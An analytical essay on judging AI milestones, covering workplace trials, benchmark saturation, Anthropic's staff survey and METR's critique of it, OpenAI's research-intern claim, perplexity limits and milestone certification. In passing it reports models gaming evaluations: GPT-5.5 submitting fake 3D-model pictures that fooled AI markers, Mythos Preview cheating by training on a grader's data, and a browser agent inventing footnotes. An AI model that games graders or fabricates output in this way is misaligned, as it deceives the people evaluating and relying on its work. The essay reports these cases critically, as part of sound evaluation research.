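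Ho picked three tasks. Claude Code had to rebuild a web page for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings, and it produced a working page whose predictions differed widely from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from supplied data. After about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, the draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's Atlas browser had to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. It got the main text onto one of the sites but made up the footnotes.

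He gave AI an even chance of being able to do the web page by late 2027, the move by mid-2028 and the article by around the start of 2029. Yet he didn't expect to lose his job by then, because he would spend more time on whatever AI still did badly. If a model wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, for instance, the staff would contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Someone who counts automated tasks will therefore tend to overestimate how much of a job has disappeared.

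Epoch then turned the idea into a regular trial. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and worst at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results.

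One October task illustrates the missing judgement. Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart contained too much information to be clear. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. All six models that Hong tested in the November round also fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

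Epoch is a small research organisation whose staff chose the tasks and marked the results, so its trial is a poor guide to work in other fields, such as insurance. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a typical project, in which a client wanted a copy of an engagement ring with a different stone. According to Scale Labs, three people mark each project and the majority decides. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good as the professional's.

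When the index came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 per cent. Several stronger models have come out since, so these figures are lower bounds for late 2026.

Better models account for only part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) ("The big ranking of AI at work") explains that the new harness included a second AI that checked the work as a fussy client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend only $50. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have led with 14.6 per cent if it had failed the other 22. The median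 project takes a professional 11.5 hours.

The organisers also tried using AI to mark the work. The AI markers ranked the models in about the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a marker could discover only by opening the 3D model. When a report gives a much higher automation figure, it is worth checking whether people or AI marked the work.

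### Why a high score can go with little use

Work usually has to be right in every important respect before anyone can use it without checking. The software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks, and EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* reports that most leading models averaged between 85 and 91 per cent but fully completed only about 30 per cent of the work. Rox may well have a commercial interest in the result, but the pattern is what simple arithmetic predicts. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each of them 89 per cent of the time, it meets all ten on

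0.89¹⁰ ≈ 31 per cent

of tasks. At 97 per cent for each requirement, it would complete 74 per cent of tasks. An improvement of eight points in the average would more than double the work that people could hand over.

This is one way effects can stay small for years and then grow quickly. Hong and colleagues expect it to happen task by task, as models become good enough for people to stop correcting them. Weak effects today are therefore poor evidence that the next model's effects will be weak.

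A model can also go unused for work it is able to do because it costs too much. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 206 professional tasks that covers only fields where the strongest models are likely to matter most, such as chip design, law and finance. They limited the set this way because they consider many tasks already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. If the gains are concentrated in a dozen fields, they will mostly not show up in a national average.

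### Employment and science in 2026

People are using AI more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. The effect on jobs is harder to tell.

Young workers are a sensible group to examine because employers often give beginners the routine work that AI does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the finding does not imply a general collapse in work. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.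 Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that have little to do with AI.

The Canadian result affects how to interpret the others. If hiring falls in all kinds of jobs, part of the fall in exposed jobs has another cause, and only the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs can count as evidence about AI. Even that difference doesn't prove that AI can do the work. A company may stop recruiting juniors because AI already does their work, or because its managers expect that it soon will.

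Freelance work is changing in a less obvious way. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies would like this to be true, but it is also what we would expect from Ho's account of his own job, in which people move to the work that AI doesn't do.

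In science, the strongest evidence so far comes from mathematics, where AI has proved results that people had sought for generations. In other fields, the evidence is mostly about how scientists use AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge help from language models almost as often as from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the models to review literature, write text and write code. These uses may speed up discoveries, but they are not discoveries themselves. Karnofsky's first description requires AI that can fill every role of a human scientist. Early evidence suggests that AI can't yet do this even in AI research and development, the field that AI companies know best, and Owen (2026) answers "No" to the question in the title of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

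### Slow adoption or missing ability

When an apparently capable system has changed little, either people have been slow to use it or it can't do the work. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise slow adoption. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that large effects don't suddenly begin at any particular level of ability. Somebody has to turn a model into products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to reorganise, which can take decades. An announcement of AGI would therefore not help businesses plan. If people defined AGI by its effects instead, they could recognise it only long afterwards.

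This argument is persuasive about the economy but less so about deliberate misuse, because a criminal who gets hold of a dangerous system doesn't have to wait for an industry to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that harm also depends on how much power people give a system and how well others defend themselves. That is true, but defenders can't prepare until they know the ability exists.

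Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doesn't expect even very capable AI to visibly change the rate of economic growth. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and couldn't find them. He thinks each spread too gradually to change the growth rate, and he expects the same of AI. If Karpathy is right, growth figures might never show that AGI had arrived.

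Patel disagrees. In an essay that December, he dismissed slow diffusion as "cope" for AI's missing abilities. He argued that a real AI worker would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. Firms, he reasoned, already go to great trouble to hire people they know little about. They pay knowledge workers trillions of dollars a year, and if AI could do the same work, AI companies would be earning a large part of that money.

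The workplace trials mostly support Patel's view of current systems. Epoch's staff want to use AI and have few old procedures to protect. They gave the models the accounts and background information a new employee would get, but still would have sent the work back. When a model became good enough at basic charts, they quickly adopted it. A hospital or a tax office would surely adopt AI more slowly, so the trials don't show that a fully capable system would transform the economy within a few years.

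More evidence of this kind would help to settle the matter elsewhere.

| What to observe | If adoption is slow | If ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners judge the work without knowing its source | They accept it, but their employers still don't buy it | They send it back |
| New firms with no old systems to replace | They produce far more per employee than established rivals | They need about as many people as their rivals |
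| One model in the year or two after its release | Its use keeps spreading to new kinds of work | Its use levels off until a better model appears |
| Companies that tried AI and stopped | They blame regulation, liability or the trouble of reorganising | They blame mistakes and the time spent checking |

The last row is the least reliable, because a bank's worry about liability may be a worry about mistakes. The first row is the most useful, and testers can arrange it in any occupation without waiting for the market.

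### When effects and scores disagree

A milestone defined by an effect is reached only when that effect occurs. Perfect scores on every benchmark would be a reason to forecast transformative AI, by Karnofsky's short definition, but would not mean that it had arrived. If a milestone is defined by an ability, a lack of effects is evidence against a high score only to the extent that the ability would have produced effects by now.

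Suppose a judge starts out thinking it equally likely that a new system has the ability or lacks it. If it has the ability, there may still be a 90 per cent chance that the statistics show nothing after one year, compared with 99 per cent if it lacks it. Seeing nothing then lowers the probability that it has the ability from 50 per cent to

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent.

After ten years the two figures might be 10 and 95 per cent, and the same lack of visible effects would lower the probability that the milestone has been reached from 50 per cent to about 10. A trial on real work can provide equally strong evidence within weeks. If practitioners would reject the work of an able system 10 per cent of the time and that of an unable one 90 per cent of the time, a single rejection also lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 10. These numbers are invented, but a well-run work trial should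 outweigh both a benchmark score and a year of economic statistics.

AI may also have large effects when it scores poorly on tests. Cheap, mediocre systems can displace workers if customers put up with the results, and companies can dismiss people because they expect AI to do their jobs in the future. Enough of these job losses might count towards transformative AI, but they would not show that a system had matched human ability.

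When people have to act before the evidence agrees, they should choose which evidence to follow based on the kind of action they are considering. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what systems can do and whether that makes an attacker's job easier, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses and productivity changes. A government that waited for growth figures before protecting its power grid would be at least four years late. Retraining accountants because of a benchmark result, however, might prove unnecessary if they still had their jobs.

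## Judging when tests are saturated and developers grade themselves

Safety measures that depend on what a system can do need a test that the system could still fail. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, developers usually give it tasks that should be easier, and argue that a model which fails those can't do the harder thing either. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all justify releasing models partly by using such tests to put an upper limit on the risk, and that suitable tests are running out.

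Scores on the MMLU exam questions rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Understanding AI notes that a model can't honestly score much above 93 per cent because some of the questions contain errors, and that companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

When tests are saturated, a judge can ask people who use the system, examine records of their use, give the system a trial project, combine many tests into one continuous measure, or bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to use such evidence in 2026, for two fairly similar milestones.

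### Combining many tests into one scale

A continuous measure is attractive because it keeps rising after individual tests are saturated. The best known is Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on the same scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. In a simple version, a model of ability *A* taking a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

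1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*A* − *D*)).

A model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Two models with abilities 4 and 5 would score 98 and 99 per cent on a test of difficulty 0, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. On a test of difficulty 4.5, they would score 38 and 62 per cent. The index therefore still needs hard tests to place the best models accurately.

A capability index also can't show where a milestone lies. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank systems but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small step in score may be a large step in ability, or the reverse. An index value of 150 doesn't show whether a system can replace a researcher until somebody finds out what systems with that value can do at work.

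### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and how the company had reduced them.

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. It acknowledged in the system card, a report published with the model, that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests. One test asked models to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new harness, more than twice its result with the usual one. Yet the model solved only 21 of 45 hard software problems on average, just under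 the pass mark for a lower threshold.

Anthropic based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a better than even chance that three months of improvements to the model's harness and tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

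Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers. Some of their other answers seemed to conflict with these, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's headline result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

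Even taken at face value, that result is weaker than it sounds. Let *q* be the share of all technical staff who would say yes. If the 16 were a random sample and answered independently, the chance that none of them would say yes is (1 − *q*)^16. The largest value of *q* that still gives this a 5 per cent chance is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17 per cent.

So the survey would be compatible with one colleague in six disagreeing. It also measures only opinions. The majority could be wrong, so the model's chance of being able to do the job could have been higher than 17 per cent.

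Colleagues' opinions aren't independent either. They use the same model with the same internal tools, talk to each other about it and work for the same employer. Survey statisticians often allow for this by replacing the number of people, *n*, with *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between their answers. With a correlation of only 0.2, 16 people count as four, and the upper bound rises from 17 to 53 per cent. If the whole staff shares a blind spot, such as what the model could do with better tools, surveying more of them will not reveal it.

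### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey. Its most damaging objection is that the lowest answer option, "unlikely", was defined as any chance below 50 per cent, so a person who thought the chance was 45 per cent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was practically zero. If a missed arrival would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions should start at 10 per cent, yet 16 people who all thought the chance was 40 per cent would have produced the same unanimous "unlikely".

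METR also thought the wording might push people towards low answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level it was meant to help rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Contacting only the five people with positive answers could have the same effect, since it gave only them a reason to reconsider. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of those conversations. One of the five never gave a direct negative answer, but Anthropic had counted that person as a no, reasoning that they "clearly" meant something different.

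Another objection is that replacement is the wrong threshold, because AI could speed up research enormously without completely replacing any researcher, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacement would not detect such a speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. This is good evidence, but most of it became available only after the release, so anyone who had to decide in February had a much weaker case.

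Anthropic handled the uncertainty sensibly in other ways. It published the original answers, included staff who were not heavy users of the model, and admitted to being in a "gray zone". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as if the threshold had been reached. Treating an uncertain case as a positive one is a reasonable response to a poor test, as long as the precautions are not too burdensome.

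*Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in the next survey one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. These numbers look much like the first answers about Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was clearly more capable. A survey of so few people can easily miss a large change in ability.

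Mythos Preview also beat the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, sometimes by cheating. In one forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them, and Anthropic discarded the affected attempts. The capability index showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where the analyst places the start of the speedup. Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research and concluded that the model still fell short, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

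An outside trial by METR and Epoch AI gave more specific evidence. Before the model's release, they tested it on an unpublished machine-learning problem, so it could not have read the answer anywhere. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers also saw that it judged the quality of ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. They had very little time, so the result is a lower bound on what the model could do.

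Surveys are still useful because staff notice failures that no test designer thought of. METR recommends surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and offering either an option for chances below 1 per cent or a free choice of percentage. Surveyors who want to clarify answers should also question some of the people who said no.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

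The original phrase left much of this open. Six months before the deadline, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks lasting a few days. The company therefore did not invent the task length to fit the result. The limitation to well-defined tasks is more of a concession, and "autonomous" fits poorly with "under human direction". OpenAI can correctly reply that human interns also work on well-defined tasks under direction.

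A bigger weakness is that the definition sets no condition that a system could clearly fail. It has no success rate, no list of tasks and no limit on how much direction people may give. The word "including" requires the system to do some tasks that take days, but not most of them. Gear Live (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI would be named in nearly every entry of the audit that Aguilera Briones proposes for definitions.

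The most quoted evidence is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the time its AI agents spend running and counting every eight hours as one. For example, a researcher who keeps four agents running for 6.2 hours each during one working day uses 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays.

That figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Four agents that fix four bugs count the same as four that all work on one bug and fail to fix it. An agent that finishes in ten minutes counts for less than one that takes all afternoon. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the figure as "more than three days of research output" for each day that people work, which OpenAI had not claimed.

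The average also doesn't show how unevenly people use the agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier estimate how often agents succeeded at what researchers asked. Success rates rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The classifier counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the rise could partly reflect better choices. The milestone is about tasks of a few days, where agents presumably need even more help.

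OpenAI was fairly open about these limits. It warned that figures such as the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that research as a whole would probably speed up less than they suggest. Arithmetic supports the second point. If agents do 60 per cent of a project ten times as fast and people do the other 40 per cent at the old speed, the project takes 0.40 + 0.06 = 46 per cent of the original time, so it finishes only about twice as fast.

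The post's most convincing evidence is that researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and that one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. Nobody had an obvious reason to produce that decline for a report. It suggests that agents had taken over some of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do, though troubleshooting is only one part of an intern's job.

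OpenAI's claim is plausible, but its figures are better evidence that the system is heavily used than that it matches an intern. Because OpenAI employs researchers, it could compare the system with interns directly without much difficulty. It could pick 50 projects at random from those it would give to interns, assign half to people and half to agents with the same amount of supervision, and have researchers grade the results without knowing who did the work.

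The two companies also had different incentives. A positive verdict would have given Anthropic extra safety duties, while OpenAI had publicly promised to reach its goal by a certain month. A judge should therefore look hardest for abilities that Anthropic missed and for lenient grading by OpenAI.

### Limits based on perplexity

Some of these difficulties would disappear if developers could agree on a number to measure instead of using job titles. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass each limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

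A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *q*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln *q*₁ + … + ln *q*ₙ) ÷ *N*,

where *n* is the last of the *N* tokens. Researchers also call this the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity itself is e raised to this power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

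overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean), that is a rise from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

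These differences are small for such large changes in ability, so the measure is useful for following progress when scores on ordinary tests have stopped rising. But people learned that 0.76 was the level for new mathematics only by seeing what the model did, since nobody could have worked it out from the definition of perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he objected that perplexity misses everything the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as coding and science problems and is rewarded for success.

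*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in 2026, gives the numbers behind the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

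Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit by training a model in a way that makes its loss worse without making it weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, with the example of a very capable model that doesn't use the letter Z. If one token in 500 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of e^−50, its log-perplexity rises by about 50 ÷ 500 = 0.1. That would move a model from 0.76 to 0.86, much of the way back to GPT-4, though it would lose little except the use of words containing Z.

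Honest measurements can also mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that lower perplexity doesn't always identify the more accurate model, because perplexity also rewards confidence. For example, suppose one model gives the right answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 51 per cent. It is always right, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the right answer 99 per cent on four questions out of five and 40 per cent on the fifth. It is wrong a fifth of the time, but its loss is only 0.19.

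Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Data can partly show how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that when perplexity stays the same, openly available reasoning models improve 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace. That would still be a large effect, but companies would probably also put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

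The disagreement is narrower than it may look because, as Larsen and colleagues note, Pachocki's own post lists the neglect of later training among the proposal's problems. It also lists that developers' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity is far from tests people can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These added measures are closer to what people worry about, but they bring back the problems of saturated tests and staff surveys.

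Perplexity is therefore more useful for deciding when to look more closely than for deciding whether a milestone has been reached. A company might agree to pause for a full round of outside tests each time its model's loss falls by 0.03, or sooner if another measure jumps.

Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

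### A contract that needed a judge

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had already required somebody to certify a milestone. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when the licensing rights would end.

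A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with the $100 billion profit test. The reported wording required OpenAI to develop systems with the *ability* to generate those profits, so someone would have had to forecast how much money a system could make, not just check the company's accounts.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, since doing so would free it from obligations to Microsoft, its largest partner. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that OpenAI's revenue payments would also continue until then. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models no longer depended on the verdict. Scientific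 American reported that this right would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but not a late one, because its work began only when OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had reached AGI and found it more profitable to keep quiet, nobody would have asked the experts. The public terms also didn't explain how the panel should decide. Without a criterion, it could only report what its members thought AGI meant.

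In February 2026, the companies said the contract's definition and procedure were unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that OpenAI may now sell through any cloud provider, and that Microsoft will profit mainly as a shareholder.

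No panel is needed to judge whether a date has arrived. A date is probably the best solution for two companies dividing money, since neither really needs to know whether AGI exists. A safety rule can't rely on a date, because it would waste effort if it took effect before the dangerous ability appeared and would be useless if it took effect afterward.

### Who should certify a milestone

The obvious candidates to judge whether a milestone has been reached are the developer, a panel of experts, a regulator and an outside evaluator such as METR. They differ in what they can see, what they know and what they stand to gain.

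| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Interest in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including unreleased models and failed tests | Knows the system better than anyone | Large, and it can favour either answer |
| Expert panel | Whatever the parties agree to show it | Broad, but members may have little experience of the system | Depends on who appoints and pays the members |
| Regulator | Can be complete if the law gives it the power to demand evidence | Often has to hire or borrow specialists | No product to sell, but exposed to political pressure |
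| Outside evaluator | Depends on the developer's permission, often for a short time | Strong in testing, weaker in some of the fields tested | Needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access |

METR's review of Anthropic illustrates the last row. METR used documents the public couldn't see to find the miscounted answer. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR disclosed the terms and wants to end such vetoes. Readers can trust this review more as a result, but they still can't know how often a veto would stop a harsher one. METR also acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to check whether automated AI research would give early warning of dangerous abilities in fields such as biological weapons.

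The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already spent a week testing whether Opus 4.6 could help with biological threats, in partnership with Anthropic, but it did so by invitation and not under a power to inspect. Kahn reports that Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. A law could give evaluators access that no developer could withdraw, which would remove the main weakness of outside review. It could also keep an outdated test in use for years, so the regulator should be able to replace tests without new legislation.

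No single party should do the whole job. The developer has to supply the evidence, because no one else has all of it. An outside evaluator should choose the tests and run some of them itself, with funding independent of the developer and the right to publish. A regulator can then make the decision if a law attaches consequences to it, or a panel can if a private contract does. Whoever decides needs a written criterion and the power to start an assessment before the developer announces anything.

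The number of certifiers who must agree should depend on whether a missed arrival or a false alarm is worse. Suppose two judges each miss a real arrival 30 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Missed arrivals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides alone | 30% | 10% |
| Either judge can trigger the verdict | 9% | 19% |
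| Both judges must agree | 51% | 1% |

Letting either judge declare the milestone reached suits precautions against a dangerous ability, while requiring both to agree suits a contract in which a false declaration would cost somebody billions. Both rules help much less if the judges rely on the same file from the developer, because a mistake in it will mislead them both. At least one judge should therefore test the system directly.

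## Revising expectations after a surprising result

Anyone who knows how often a test gives the wrong answer can work out how much a single result should change their mind. When a system unexpectedly passes a test, the system may be better than people thought, or the test may be easier. An unexpected failure may come from a weak system or from conditions that held a good one back.

### How much one result should count

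In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 100 have some general ability. A judge who picks one at random starts with a 10 per cent probability that it has the ability. Systems with the ability pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and systems without it pass 5 per cent of the time. So 95 of the 100 systems with the ability pass, along with 45 of the other 900. If the judge's system passes, the probability that it has the ability is 95 ÷ (95 + 45), or about 68 per cent.

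This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *a* is the starting probability, *s* the pass rate of able systems and *f* the pass rate of the others, then

probability of the ability after a pass = (*a* × *s*) ÷ (*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*).

If 60 per cent of the systems without the ability would also pass, perhaps because the answers are on the internet, then 540 of them pass along with the 95 able ones. A pass then raises the probability only to 15 per cent.

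The same reasoning applies to failures. Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that a system has the ability, and the system fails the test. If systems with the ability fail 5 per cent of the time and systems without it fail 95 per cent of the time, the probability that this system has it drops to 32 per cent. But if the test conditions make systems with the ability fail 60 per cent of the time, as a harness that discards a model's reasoning might, the probability drops only to 85 per cent.

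Judges rarely know how many systems without the ability would pass the test. Suppose a judge thinks the test is equally likely to be sound or leaky. If it is sound, 5 per cent of systems without the ability pass, and if it is leaky, 60 per cent do. The table again starts from a 10 per cent probability that the system has the ability. The last two rows assume that practitioners also try the system on real work, and that they accept its work 90 per cent of the time if it has the ability and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

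| What the judge knows | The system has the ability | The test is leaky |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 50% |
| The system passed | 25% | 82% |
| It passed, and practitioners accepted its work | 75% | 61% |
| It passed, and practitioners rejected its work | 3% | 91% |

A surprising pass leads the judge to think better of the system and to trust the test less. Showing whether the system is more capable than expected or the test is weaker requires a different kind of evidence.

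### Fair revision and moved goalposts

It can therefore be reasonable to think less of a test because a system passed it. But the judge in the table had given the leak an even chance before seeing the result. Someone who called the test sound until the system passed, and then adopted the 60 per cent figure to keep the probability low, would be moving the goalposts. New evidence about the test, like the evidence against the Winograd schemas, is a good reason to adopt the higher figure at any time.

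Bayes' rule also means that a judge can't expect a test to raise or lower their estimate on average. On the sound test, the 140 of 1,000 systems that pass each have a 68 per cent chance of having the ability, and the 860 that fail each have a 0.6 per cent chance. The average over all 1,000 is still 10 per cent. If a pass would raise a judge's estimate, a failure has to lower it, and a person who would hold the same opinion after either result isn't treating the test as evidence.

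A pass and a failure can change the probability by different amounts. On a test known to be leaky, a pass raises the probability from 10 to 15 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 1.4 per cent. So a sceptic who gives more weight to a failure than to a pass is not necessarily being unfair. But the sceptic still has to accept the small rise after each pass, and passes on five independent tests of this kind would bring the probability to 53 per cent. Real tests are seldom independent, since one flaw, such as leaked answers, can affect them all.

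### Patel's case for changing the standard

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that some shifting of the goalposts is justified. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. By late 2025, AI had acquired general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he used to think it lacked. Yet AI companies were not earning the trillions of dollars he would expect from such automation. He concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised, and that his earlier definition of AGI was too narrow.

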